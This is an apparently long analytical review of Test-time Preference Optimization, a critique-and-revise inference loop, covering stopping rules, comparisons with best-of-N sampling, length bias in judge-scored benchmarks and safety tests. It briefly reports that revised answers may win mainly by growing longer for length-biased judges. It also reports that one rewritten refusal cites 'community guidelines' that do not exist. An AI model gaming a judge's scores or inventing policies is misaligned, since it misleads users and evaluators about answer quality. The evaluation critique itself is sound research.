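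Poor feedback is only one possible cause of such failures. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks that a program can check, such as hitting an exact word count while keeping certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed every remaining fault, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Several models kept improving into the last rounds on the word-count tasks, while most of the improvement on word-placement tasks came early.

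Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Runs with more repetition in the first four revisions were much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after Jiang and colleagues adjusted for how far the draft was from its target. When they deleted the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B was 42 percentage points more likely to stop repeating itself at the next step, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points. TPO already discards earlier critiques, and this result suggests that doing so helps the policy model produce new answers more than it helps it produce correct ones.

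Llama 3.1 70B, from the same family as TPO's main policy model, averaged 72.6% on these tasks, compared with 99.0% for Claude Opus 5. The strongest models of 2026 therefore rarely fail when the feedback is exact. TPO's feedback is a guess at what the reward model will score highly, and *RefineBench* (2025) suggests this difference matters. On 1,000 problems from 11 fields, most models gained little over five turns of unguided revision but improved substantially when told what was missing. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that even models given high-quality feedback over several rounds levelled off below the score they could in theory have reached.

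Variety tends to shrink as the rounds go on. In the recursive self-aggregation experiments, answers to a set of competition mathematics problems became more diverse after the first round and then steadily less so over ten rounds. For a problem with one right answer, this may just mean that good answers are replacing worse ones. It's more of a loss for open questions. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) describes a system that lists the weaknesses of research papers. With Llama 3 8B, a round of feedback made the listed points more accurate, but the list covered fewer of the known weaknesses because the model polished its earlier points instead of adding new ones.

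Repeated revision can improve an answer on one measure while making it worse on another, so tracking only one can hide the decline. In *GIER*, Dewri (2025) had GPT-4.1 pick the sentences of a privacy policy that answer a user's question, then criticise and revise its selection five times. The share of relevant sentences it found rose from 45% to 66%, but the share of its chosen sentences that were relevant fell from 68% to 53%.

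### When to stop

TPO stops after $D$ rounds regardless of the scores, and the rival method of Mo and colleagues also runs to a preset maximum. A fixed number of rounds wastes computation on queries that needed only one and stops others while their answers are still improving.

One alternative is to let the model decide when to stop. TPO's prompt for revision instructions already allows an empty reply, which the program could treat as a signal to stop, but the desert example suggests that the policy model would seldom give one. In a related task, described in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), each model repeatedly revised its own standing instructions and could declare itself finished. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine.

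Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, use scores and costs to decide when to stop. They had three small commercial models improve programs for ten rounds on 50 tasks. Each program received a score $x$ between 0 and 1 for correctness, speed and memory use. Like TPO, their loop keeps the best result so far. Most of the gain came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose by about the same amount every round.

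If a point of score is worth $\beta$ and a round costs $c$, their optimal rule amounts to stopping as soon as

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[x_{k+1} - x_k \mid x_k\big] \le c,$$

that is, when the expected gain from one more round is worth no more than the round costs. In their data, the expected gain shrinks as the score rises, and the best score can't fall. Once another round isn't worth its cost, it therefore never will be again, and the rule reduces to a single threshold: stop when the score reaches $\alpha^*$. On 50 new tasks, this rule gave a better balance of quality and cost than any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models and all four values of $\beta$ they tried.

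TPO can't adopt the threshold directly, because its reward scores are comparable only within a query. The program could instead stop when a round raises the best score by less than some minimum, but five unlucky rewrites could then end a run that still had room to improve. Wu and colleagues guard against a similar problem by waiting for two consecutive revisions that each change less than 2% of the text and barely alter its length. A rule like that would save no work in TPO's default of two rounds, so it would be useful only in runs with more rounds.

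## Does the written criticism add anything to sampling and selecting?

TPO samples several answers, selects among them with a reward model, and criticises and rewrites the best one. Best-of-N sampling already does the first two. If those two steps produced most of the gain, users could skip the critiques and avoid the extra wait.

Rewriting does seem to add something to sampling and selecting. It's less clear how much the criticism adds to rewriting, because a model that gets a second try at an answer often improves it without any feedback. Different comparisons isolate different parts of the loop:

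| Comparison | What it isolates | Did Li and colleagues run it? |
|---|---|---|
| One answer against best-of-N | Sampling and selecting | No |
| Best-of-N against TPO | Criticism and rewriting together | Yes |
| Rewriting without criticism against TPO | Criticism | No |
| Revision baseline against TPO | Showing a rejected response | Yes |
| Critiques with false labels, or from another query, against TPO | Whether the content of the critique matters | No |

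Sampling and selecting share a row because extra answers help only if there is a way to pick out a better one. A random pick from 15 answers is no better on average than a single answer.

### TPO against best-of-N

Li and colleagues compared TPO, using two rounds and 15 answers in total, with best-of-30 and best-of-60. A GPT-4 judge compared the two methods' answers to each query. The queries came from AlpacaEval 2, HH-RLHF and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries. The slides that Li and colleagues presented at the conference give TPO's win rate on each set:

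| Test set | Against best-of-30 | Against best-of-60 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 60.3% | 53.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 74.2% | 59.7% |
| Average | 65.2% | 57.5% |

TPO generated only 15 answers, or 19 texts counting its critiques and revision instructions, yet it beat best-of-30 and best-of-60 sampling. If reward scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 15 ordinary answers is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.04 for the best of 30 and 2.32 for the best of 60. Sampling and selecting alone would therefore leave TPO about 0.58 standard deviations behind best-of-60. If GPT-4's preferences roughly follow the reward scores, rewriting must have made up at least that much.

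The sample was small, though. Li and colleagues say they randomly selected 100 instances from the three sets, which could mean 100 from each or 100 altogether. For a true win rate of 50%, the standard error with $n$ queries is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}},$$

or 5 percentage points for 100 queries. If there were 100 queries per set, a win rate has to exceed about 59.8% to differ from a tie at the usual 5% significance level. All three results against best-of-30 pass, but none of those against best-of-60 does. The 53.5% on Arena-Hard is well within the range of a tie, while the 59.7% on HH-RLHF only just misses. The average of 57.5% would rest on 300 queries and still be clearly above 50%.

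If there were only 100 queries altogether, the standard error for each set would be nearly 9 points. In that case, only the 74.2% on HH-RLHF would be clearly different from a tie, and even the average against best-of-60 could be due to chance.

That 74.2% may also be partly luck. TPO's win rate against best-of-N on HH-RLHF fell by 14.5 points when N rose from 30 to 60, compared with 1.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Doubling the samples should raise the best score by only about 0.28 standard deviations, which seems too little to explain a 14.5-point drop.

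Length alone may also explain some of TPO's wins. Language-model judges tend to score longer answers higher, and these win rates include no correction for length. Best-of-N can only choose among answers of the length the model normally writes, whereas TPO's revision instructions often call for more detail. In the desert example, the rewrite was about 70% longer than the answer it started from.

Earlier work found less benefit from criticism. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that, with roughly equal computation, writing several answers and keeping the best worked about as well as writing several critiques and using the most helpful one to revise the answer. Rewriting the answer several times without a critique and keeping the best version appeared to do better than either, although the results were noisy.

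In that study, rewriting with a critique beat rewriting without one only when the most helpful of several critiques was chosen. TPO writes one critique per round and uses it whatever its quality. But it writes and scores several rewrites, so the natural control is a version of TPO that asks for five rewrites per round without a critique. The study's result may not carry over to current models, because the models of 2022 were much weaker and the small ones gained little or nothing from either kind of rewriting.

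### TPO against the revision baseline

The revision baseline critiques the best answer without showing a rejected one. Li and colleagues ran this baseline and TPO for five rounds each and plotted the average reward score of the new answers.

The baseline also improved the SFT model's answers with either reward model, but TPO improved them more from the second round onwards. For the preference-trained models, the baseline added little, while TPO still raised the scores. The baseline may have added little because preference training had already taught these models to write the fuller, better-organised answers that general criticism encourages.

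So the rejected response helps, but it could do so in at least two ways. The contrast may show the policy model what the reward model scores highly, which is how Li and colleagues interpret it. The rejected response may also just be a second source of material. In the animation example, the rewrite included a program that appeared only in the rejected response. Showing the policy model both answers without indicating which scored higher could separate these explanations.

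TPO's lead opened up in the second round, which is slightly puzzling because a rejected response left over from the first batch should become less useful in later rounds. The result suggests that even an old rejected response is worth showing to the model.

This test used only the reward model's scores, which the loop also uses to select answers. The results show that the contrast helps TPO raise those scores. Li and colleagues didn't have GPT-4 or people compare TPO's answers with the baseline's.

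### What the critique can know about the scores

The reward model passes very little information to the policy model. Choosing the best and worst of five answers selects one of $5 \times 4 = 20$ ordered pairs, which conveys at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits. Once both answers are in the prompt, the labels "chosen" and "rejected" add at most one bit.

The policy model could often have guessed even which answer the reward model preferred. Almost anyone would expect a detailed answer about desert water to score higher than a single sentence. The label is most informative when the reward model prefers the answer that looks worse, but then the policy model has to come up with a reason. If the reward model had favoured the robotics answer for its numbered list, the critique would probably still have praised it for naming five universities, and the next revision would have focused on adding content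 instead of improving the formatting.

Guessing why an answer was preferred may still work fairly well. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) had 411 finance professionals assess answers to 520 queries about companies. For each query, the professionals compared three answers, voted for the best and commented on its strengths and on what would improve it. A language model then revised answers using either the comments or only the winning answer and the alternatives. With the latter, it had to infer what made the winner better. This second method is close to TPO's critique step, with human votes in place of a reward model.

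Another 100 professionals compared the originals with both kinds of revision for 50 of the queries, without knowing which was which. They rated both kinds significantly better than the originals and similar to each other overall. Revisions based on comments contained more improvements specific to finance, while those based on votes were better at cutting irrelevant material.

However, the suggestions for improvement in the comments averaged only 12 words, and nearly a third were blank or had five words or fewer, so this may not have been a fair test of the real reasons. The prompt for vote-based revision also asked the model to apply good practice in the field, which it could have done without any votes. Ling and colleagues did not test a version with random votes, which would have shown how much the real votes contributed.

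### Testing with the wrong critique

The most direct test would be to give the policy model a deliberately bad critique and see whether its answers still improve. In one version, the experimenter swaps the labels in the critique prompt, so that the policy model explains why the worse answer won. The rewrite should still start from the better answer, because otherwise the test would also change the starting point. In another version, the critique comes from a different query, so it has the usual form and tone but its content is irrelevant.

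Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, ran the second version outside TPO. They had Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, revise its answers to WritingBench tasks, which test writing ability, and varied only the feedback. The first answers averaged 72.33 points.

| Feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | +1.01 |
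| Trained critic's critique of a different example | +0.55 |
| Critique from gpt-oss-120B, not trained for this | +1.49 |
| Trained critic's critique of the right answer | +2.78 |

The trained critic was another copy of Qwen3-8B. During its training, a judge model gave high marks to critiques that identified a real weakness, that the reviser followed, and that improved the aspect of the answer they addressed.

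The content of a critique can matter. The trained critic's feedback gained 1.77 points more than a generic critique did, and the same kind of feedback attached to the wrong answer did worse than no feedback. But the answers improved in every case, even with an irrelevant critique, so some of the benefit comes from having a second try.

The gpt-oss-120B row is the closer comparison for TPO, whose policy model also has no special training in criticism. In that row, about two-thirds of the gain would have come without specific feedback. The proportion may differ for TPO, which uses a larger policy model, shows it a rejected response and keeps the highest-scoring of many answers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that most of TPO's improvement comes from the content of the critiques.

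Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the models. A judge model rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average these critiques improved the revised answers little more than smaller critics' did. Larger revisers followed the same critiques more closely and improved their answers more. For TPO, where one model does both jobs, this suggests that skill at revising may matter more than skill at criticism.

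Strong models can also find many faults unaided. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tests how often a model fixes a known problem in an answer with and without outside feedback. On 1,000 natural examples, the larger model fixed 70% of the problems by itself and 89% with feedback, while the smaller one fixed 26% and 53%. Criticism therefore adds less as models improve. In TPO, the policy model writes the criticism itself, so apart from the ranking, the criticism contains nothing the model couldn't have worked out alone.

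### Is the written advice a gradient?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues have a reasonable case for calling written advice a gradient in systems with several steps. Suppose a prompt leads a model to write an answer, and a second model evaluates that answer. To improve the prompt, TextGrad first asks how the answer should change, and then how the prompt should change to bring about that better answer:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prompt}} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\!\left(\text{Prompt},\ \text{Answer},\ \frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Answer}}\right)$$

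Here $\nabla_{\text{LLM}}$ is a request to a language model for feedback on the prompt, given the answer and the feedback on that answer. Neural-network training similarly uses the chain rule of calculus to trace an error backwards through each layer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also drew practical features from the analogy. For example, TextGrad joins the written feedback on several answers, just as training software adds up the gradients from a batch of examples. On one set of reasoning questions, TextGrad's revisions to a prompt raised accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9%.

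TPO uses little of this machinery. It revises the answer directly, so there are no intermediate steps to trace feedback through, and it handles one query at a time, so there is no batch. The analogy therefore rests only on the claim that the advice points towards a higher score.

Melcer and colleagues give reasons to doubt that claim for instructions that must work across many questions. They found no significant harm from false solutions. They also ran the procedure for ten passes over the same 30 practice questions. Gradient descent would normally keep raising the score on those questions, eventually by memorising them, but the procedure's accuracy was about the same after ten passes as after the first. It also didn't learn the practice solutions when they were consistently false.

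One of the best instructions came from a mistake. The task was a set of puzzles about who is lying, in which the right answer is occasionally "unknown". A model acting as critic wrongly stated that one puzzle had a definite solution. The feedback generalised this into a rule that such puzzles always have one, and the rewritten instruction told the model never to accept "unknown" too early. Although the rule was false, accuracy rose because "unknown" was usually the wrong answer.

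In the same setting, Melcer and colleagues tested a version of the procedure that checks new instructions on separate questions and keeps only improvements. This version did significantly better than adopting each new instruction unchecked when it chose from five candidates at a time, but not when it checked only one. Much of the benefit seems to have come from having more candidates to choose from, and the main worry about TPO is that its gains do too.

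In an exploratory test on arithmetic problems, however, using the false solutions to choose between candidates as well as to write the feedback lowered accuracy. Using them for feedback alone had not done harm, so the result fits the view that much of the improvement comes from selection.

Hill climbing may be a better comparison for TPO. A hill-climbing program tries changes to its best solution so far and keeps any that raise the score. The changes don't have to be well chosen, as long as some of them help. If TPO works this way, each round starts from a better answer, so the average score of new answers can rise from round to round even if the criticism is generic. The rising curves that Li and colleagues report fit both this explanation and theirs.

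The swapped-label test would help decide between the two explanations. False labels should make the new answers worse, or at least stop them improving, if the critiques work like a gradient, but should make little difference if the critiques work mainly by prompting varied rewrites. TPO's lead over the revision baseline is some evidence that the critiques tell the model which way to change its answer, but the baseline left out the whole rejected response, not just its label.

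### How fully do models follow feedback?

Even correct advice helps only if the model acts on it. *Feedback Friction* tested this under nearly ideal conditions. A model had up to ten attempts at a problem, and GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained what had gone wrong without revealing the answer. The models tested included Llama 3.3 70B, two Llama 4 models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2024 and 2025.

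Detailed feedback helped much more than telling the model only that its answer was wrong. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, it raised the final accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B by 26.7 percentage points, or eight problems. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the gain was 6.6 points. The model had the same number of attempts either way, so this is good evidence that the content of feedback can matter. However, the feedback was based on a known correct answer, and TPO critiques are written without anything comparable.

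On the mathematics problems, even the best model ended 15 to 25 points below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. A model classified why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the problems it never solved. In 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the test and on whether Claude used extended reasoning, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to apply it. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with 96% of the classifications.

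The cause remains unknown. Models that were more confident in their first answer were no more resistant, and neither familiar topics nor longer solutions explained the failures. Different models also kept failing on different questions. The two Llama 4 models did better when they wrote 25 answers and discarded any they had already tried, but this didn't close the gap.

Advice on open questions is usually easier to follow than a correction to a proof, since adding an example takes no new insight. Even so, the policy model in the desert example followed only two of its own four suggestions. TPO partly compensates by generating five rewrites per round. Only one of them has to follow a good suggestion, and the reward model can reject those that follow a bad one. This also makes it hard to judge the critiques by the final answer, because one rewrite that is good by chance can be enough for a round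 to succeed.

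## How large are the gains on standard tests?

Two rounds of TPO raised every benchmark score that Li and colleagues report for the three models they ran it on. Some increases are large, but others are too small to distinguish from chance. The largest are on benchmarks scored by language models, which tend to favour longer answers. Correcting for length cuts the SFT model's gain on AlpacaEval 2 to about a fifth of its raw size. The gain in mathematics is more trustworthy because the answers are either right or wrong. The safety results are only weak evidence of improvement.

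### Models and test sets

Li and colleagues ran the benchmarks with the same three 2024 policy models as in the five-round runs: Llama-3.1-70B-SFT and two preference-trained models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the 22-billion-weight Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409. For comparison only, they added Llama-3.1-70B-DPO, which they trained from the SFT model on about 64,000 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also used the same reward models, pairing FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 (FsfairX) with all three policy models and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM (the Tulu reward model) with the SFT model in a separate run.

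| Test set | Prompts | What it tests | What the score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | following general instructions | win rate against a baseline model, according to a language-model judge |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | difficult user queries | win rate against GPT-4-0314, according to a language-model judge |
| HH-RLHF | 500 | conversations with an assistant | average FsfairX score |
| BeaverTails-Evaluation | 700 | responses to potentially harmful prompts | average FsfairX score |
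| XSTest | 450 | refusing unsafe requests but not harmless ones that sound unsafe | share of correct refusals and correct replies, according to a classifier called WildGuard |
| MATH-500 | 500 | mathematics problems | share of correct answers |

The 500 HH-RLHF prompts are a sample, while the other test sets are complete. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so a high win rate there doesn't mean the model could compete with the best models of 2025 or 2026.

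### Does the SFT model overtake the preference-trained one?

The table shows the SFT model's scores with and without TPO, and the DPO and Instruct models' scores without TPO. The standard setting is $N=5$, $D=2$, and the large setting is $N=20$, $D=5$ with FsfairX.

| Measure | SFT | SFT + TPO, FsfairX | SFT + TPO, Tulu | SFT + TPO, large | DPO | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 27.8 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 37.8 | 32.3 | 36.9 |
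| AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | 16.8 | 40.5 | 39.5 | 55.7 | 23.1 | 34.9 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 44.1 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| HH-RLHF (reward) | −4.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −2.8 | −0.5 |
| BeaverTails (reward) | −7.2 | −4.8 | −4.1 | −4.1 | −6.7 | −6.4 |
| XSTest (%) | 87.8 | 90.4 | 89.8 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 88.7 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 61.8 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 71.8 | 63.4 | 66.4 |

Li and colleagues say in the abstract of their conference paper that the SFT model can surpass Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct after a few rounds. At the standard setting, it does so on most measures. With the FsfairX reward model, it falls short of Instruct on the length-controlled win rate (33.0% against 36.9%) and narrowly on HH-RLHF (−0.6 against −0.5). With the Tulu reward model, it surpasses Instruct on HH-RLHF but still not on the length-controlled win rate.

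At the large setting, the SFT model is ahead on every measure, but its lead on the length-controlled win rate is only 0.9 points. This is effectively a tie, because with 805 prompts the standard error of the difference between two win rates of this size is roughly 2.4 points. Even the SFT model's 3.9-point deficit at the standard setting could be chance. Its clearest leads in percentage terms are in the two raw win rates, 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.7 on Arena-Hard, which don't adjust for length.

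In this comparison, the SFT model also gets 15 answers to choose from, or 120 at the large setting, while Instruct gets one. When Instruct also uses the loop, it regains most of its advantage. The next table shows Li and colleagues' results for the two preference-trained models, using FsfairX and the standard setting.

| Measure | Instruct | Instruct + TPO | Mistral-Small | Mistral-Small + TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
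| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 36.9 | 39.1 | 45.7 | 53.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | 34.9 | 48.5 | 38.5 | 60.5 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 59.0 | 69.5 | 53.8 | 72.2 |
| HH-RLHF (reward) | −0.5 | 1.3 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| BeaverTails (reward) | −6.4 | −3.6 | −5.2 | −3.4 |
| XSTest (%) | 88.7 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 90.7 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 66.4 | 71.6 | 57.6 | 62.2 |

When both models use TPO, the Instruct model leads the SFT model by 6.1 points on the length-controlled win rate, 8.0 on the raw win rate, 1.9 on HH-RLHF and 1.2 on BeaverTails. The two are nearly level on Arena-Hard, XSTest and mathematics. TPO can therefore make up for missing preference training on some tests, but a preference-trained model still benefits from TPO and often scores higher.

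Li and colleagues also compare their results with public leaderboards. The SFT model's 70.5% on Arena-Hard is higher than the score listed for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a model nearly six times its size, and Mistral-Small's length-controlled 53.4% is close to that of GPT-4-Turbo. But leaderboard entries normally rest on one answer per prompt, so these comparisons have the same imbalance. Mistral-Small also started at 45.7%, well above either Llama model, so TPO added only 7.7 points.

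### How much of the gain is length?

On AlpacaEval 2, TPO with FsfairX raised the SFT model's raw win rate from 16.8% to 40.5%, but raised its length-controlled win rate only from 27.8% to 33.0%.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced the correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), because a model could raise its win rate just by writing more. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model, and the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's. In simplified form,

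$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(m + \ell(\Delta) + q_x\big),$$

where $m$ reflects how good the model is relative to the baseline, $\ell(\Delta)$ is the effect of a length difference $\Delta$, and $q_x$ allows for the model being better at some instructions than others. Setting $\ell(\Delta)$ to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The average over all 805 prompts is the length-controlled win rate.

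Before TPO, the length correction raised the SFT model's win rate by 11.0 points, which implies that its answers were usually shorter than the baseline's and that the judge scored them lower for it. After TPO, the correction lowered the win rate by 7.5 points, so the answers had probably become longer than the baseline's. Li and colleagues don't report average lengths for these tests, but most of the rewrites in their examples are longer than the original answers.

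About 22% of the raw gain in percentage points remains after correcting for length. Percentage points can mislead here, because raising a win rate from 5% to 10% takes a larger improvement than raising it from 45% to 50%. Log-odds, the units of the regression, avoid this problem and give nearly the same result. In log-odds, the raw rate rose by about 1.22 and the length-controlled rate by about 0.25, or 20% as much.

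The same calculation for the other runs puts this figure in context.

| Change | Raw gain (points) | Length-controlled gain (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, DPO training | 6.3 | 4.5 | 71% |
| SFT model, TPO with FsfairX | 23.7 | 5.2 | 22% |
| SFT model, TPO with Tulu | 22.7 | 5.4 | 24% |
| SFT model, TPO at the large setting | 38.9 | 10.0 | 26% |
| Instruct, TPO | 13.6 | 2.2 | 16% |
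| Mistral-Small, TPO | 22.0 | 7.7 | 35% |

Once length is taken into account, two rounds of TPO with FsfairX improved the SFT model by almost the same amount as DPO training. TPO led the DPO model by 0.7 points on the length-controlled rate and by 17.4 points on the raw rate. Both methods used FsfairX to choose the preferred and rejected answers, so TPO's extra length probably comes from its revision instructions, which usually ask for more detail.

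The other 78% of the raw gain may still have value, since a longer answer may contain something the user wanted. The length correction removes whatever goes along with length, and can't separate useful detail from padding. But someone who wants better answers of about the same length should expect something closer to the five-point gain. A user could also get longer answers by asking the SFT model for them, but Li and colleagues didn't test this as a comparison.

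The paper reports no length correction for Arena-Hard, where the SFT model gained 25.6 points. If length accounted for the same share of the gain as on AlpacaEval 2, the corrected gain would be about five or six points. This is only a rough guess, since Arena-Hard's queries are harder and its judge may give more weight to whether a solution works.

### Which measures are independent of the loop?

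The HH-RLHF and BeaverTails results are the least independent, because FsfairX scores the answers and also guides most of the runs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the SFT model's 3.5-point rise on HH-RLHF would mean that people prefer the new answer about 97% of the time. This figure depends on FsfairX staying accurate for answers that the loop selected for their high FsfairX scores, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

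In the run with the Tulu reward model, the loop never used FsfairX, yet the FsfairX score on HH-RLHF still rose from −4.1 to 0.1. The gain can't come only from quirks peculiar to FsfairX. This is only a partial check, because both reward models are based on Llama 3 models and were trained on preference data, so they may share faults, such as overrating long answers.

The run that used the Tulu reward model earned higher FsfairX scores than the run that used FsfairX itself, by 0.7 points on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. This is odd, because selecting answers by their FsfairX score should raise that score more than selecting them by another model's score. The pairs that the Tulu model chose may have led to more useful critiques. Li and colleagues don't comment on the difference.

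AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are more independent, because their judge is not used in the loop. *RainbowPO* reports that the AlpacaEval evaluator was checked against 20,000 human annotations, and that correcting for length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's model rankings and Chatbot Arena's, which are based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the length-controlled win rate ranks ordinary models well, but weaker evidence that it is reliable for answers that a reward model has selected over many rounds, since the judge and the reward model may be wrong about the same answers.

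Li and colleagues' conference poster gives the same figures as the preprint, including 77.5% on Arena-Hard and 71.8% on MATH-500 at the large setting. They had no people rate the answers. In a summary for general readers, they say that one or two rounds significantly improve the model's "alignment with human values", but their experiments directly support a narrower claim, that the answers score higher with reward models and language-model judges.

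MATH-500 is the most independent test, because whether an answer is right doesn't depend on a reward model or a judge's taste. With FsfairX, the SFT model improved from 309 to 356 correct answers out of 500, a gain of 9.4 percentage points. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Instruct gained 26 correct answers and Mistral-Small gained 23. These gains are consistent with the SFT result, but neither is conclusive by itself.

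The result is also a little surprising because Self-Refine gained little on mathematics problems without outside feedback. TPO does get outside feedback from a reward model, but that model is trained on preferences and doesn't check proofs.

However, selection alone could explain the gain in mathematics. The SFT model solves about 62% of the problems on one attempt, so 15 attempts will often include a correct one even for a problem it usually gets wrong. Li and colleagues didn't check this by running best-of-N sampling on MATH-500.

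More computation also did little for accuracy on this test. Going from the standard 15 answers per problem to 120 raised the number of correct answers from 356 to 359, while the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by a further 15.2 points and the length-controlled rate by 4.8.

### Does TPO make answers safer?

Li and colleagues used two safety tests, and neither shows clearly that TPO reduces harmful answers.

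On XSTest, the SFT model's accuracy rose from 87.8% to 90.4%, which is 12 more correct responses out of 450. Treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.878 \times 0.122}{450} + \frac{0.904 \times 0.096}{450}} \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 6.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. Both runs used the same prompts, and a paired comparison might be more decisive, but it would require knowing how many responses got better and how many got worse. Li and colleagues report only the totals.

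All three models improved slightly on XSTest, which is mildly encouraging, but the large setting, at 89.6%, did no better than the standard one. Accuracy counts both answering an unsafe request and refusing a harmless one as mistakes, so a model could improve its score by refusing fewer harmless requests while remaining just as willing to answer unsafe ones.

The BeaverTails scores rose more, from −7.2 to −4.8 for the SFT model in Li and colleagues' results, and by 2.8 points for Instruct. But these are averages of FsfairX's scores, not counts of harmful answers. An average can rise because the model stops giving dangerous instructions, phrases its refusals more politely, or adds detail to answers that were already harmless.

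The examples in the preprint show how the score could rise without any change in safety. In one, a user asks how to shoot a local politician. The chosen and rejected responses are both refusals, and in its critique the model prefers the one with more explanation. The revision instructions recommend showing empathy, suggesting legal ways to take part in politics and citing community guidelines. The rewrite is still a refusal, but at 113 words it is more than twice as long as the chosen response. In it, the model also tells the user that the request breaks "our community guidelines", although nothing else in the example indicates that such guidelines exist.

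In another example, a user quotes Thomas Jefferson's line about the tree of liberty and asks who deserves to shed blood over the state of Washington. Both first answers are again refusals. This time the rewrite drops the explicit refusal, briefly puts the quotation in its historical context and recommends peaceful action. The new reply is arguably better, and it doesn't name anyone. But the example shows that the loop can turn a refusal into an answer, which could do harm if the reward model scored a helpful reply higher than a refusal when the model should refuse.

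A more direct test would count the harmful answers on BeaverTails before and after TPO, using a judge that has no part in the loop. Li and colleagues could have used WildGuard, which they already used for XSTest, because it detects safety risks as well as refusals.

Other groups have designed critique and revision specifically for harmful requests. *MetaSC* (2025) describes a loop in which the model identifies how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal and then revises it. Another model call uses the whole exchange to rewrite the safety specification, the written principle that guides the critiques. The next query starts with the new specification, so unlike TPO, the system can use earlier mistakes to improve later answers.

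*CARE* (2025) intervenes while the model is still writing, whereas TPO needs a complete answer first. When the system is about to roll back an unsafe passage, it gives the model the request and the partial answer and prompts it for a short self-criticism that begins with an apology. The model then continues from that self-criticism instead of from the unsafe passage.

*RedDebate* (2025) compares two kinds of guidance for revising unsafe answers. One is a set of written rules, as in Constitutional AI. The other combines feedback from several models with a memory of earlier lessons, and it had a lower error rate after the same number of revisions. This suggests that more specific guidance makes revision more effective against harmful answers. However, the two methods differ in both the source of feedback and the use of memory, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

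All of these methods instruct the model to look for harm or give it rules about harm. TPO's critique prompt only has the model explain why one answer was chosen and another rejected, so only the reward model's ranking or the policy model's existing tendencies can push the answers towards safety. If every answer in the first batch is harmful, the least bad one becomes the chosen response, and the critique may well praise it for being thorough.

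## What have other groups found when they ran or altered the method?

At least two other groups have run TPO. It raised most of the scores they measured, some by a lot and others by no more than chance could explain, and it lowered a few. Both groups used TPO as a baseline for their own methods to beat, so they had little reason to tune it. Their results are still useful because they cover models and tasks that Li and colleagues didn't try.

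### Merging several good answers

Mo and colleagues object that TPO revises only one of several good answers, so they designed the Textual Self-Attention Network (TSAN) to merge those answers. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026.

TSAN is named after self-attention, which a language model uses to weigh pieces of text by relevance and blend them accordingly. The model does this through arithmetic on a "query", "keys" and "values". In TSAN, the query is the user's question, and a numbered list of good answers serves as both keys and values.

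1. The program takes the four highest-scoring answers so far.
2. A language model writes an analysis of each answer's relevance and merits, which Mo and colleagues call a "textual attention score".
3. Guided by that analysis, the model merges the four answers into one.
4. The model criticises the merged answer and turns the critique into revision instructions, using the same TextGrad prompt as TPO.
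5. The model writes four revised answers, and the reward model scores them.

Like TPO, TSAN returns the highest-scoring answer from any round, but it compares good answers only with one another, without a rejected response. Mo and colleagues put TSAN's computation at 11.78 petaFLOPs (million billion arithmetic operations) per query, about 27% more than TPO's 9.3.

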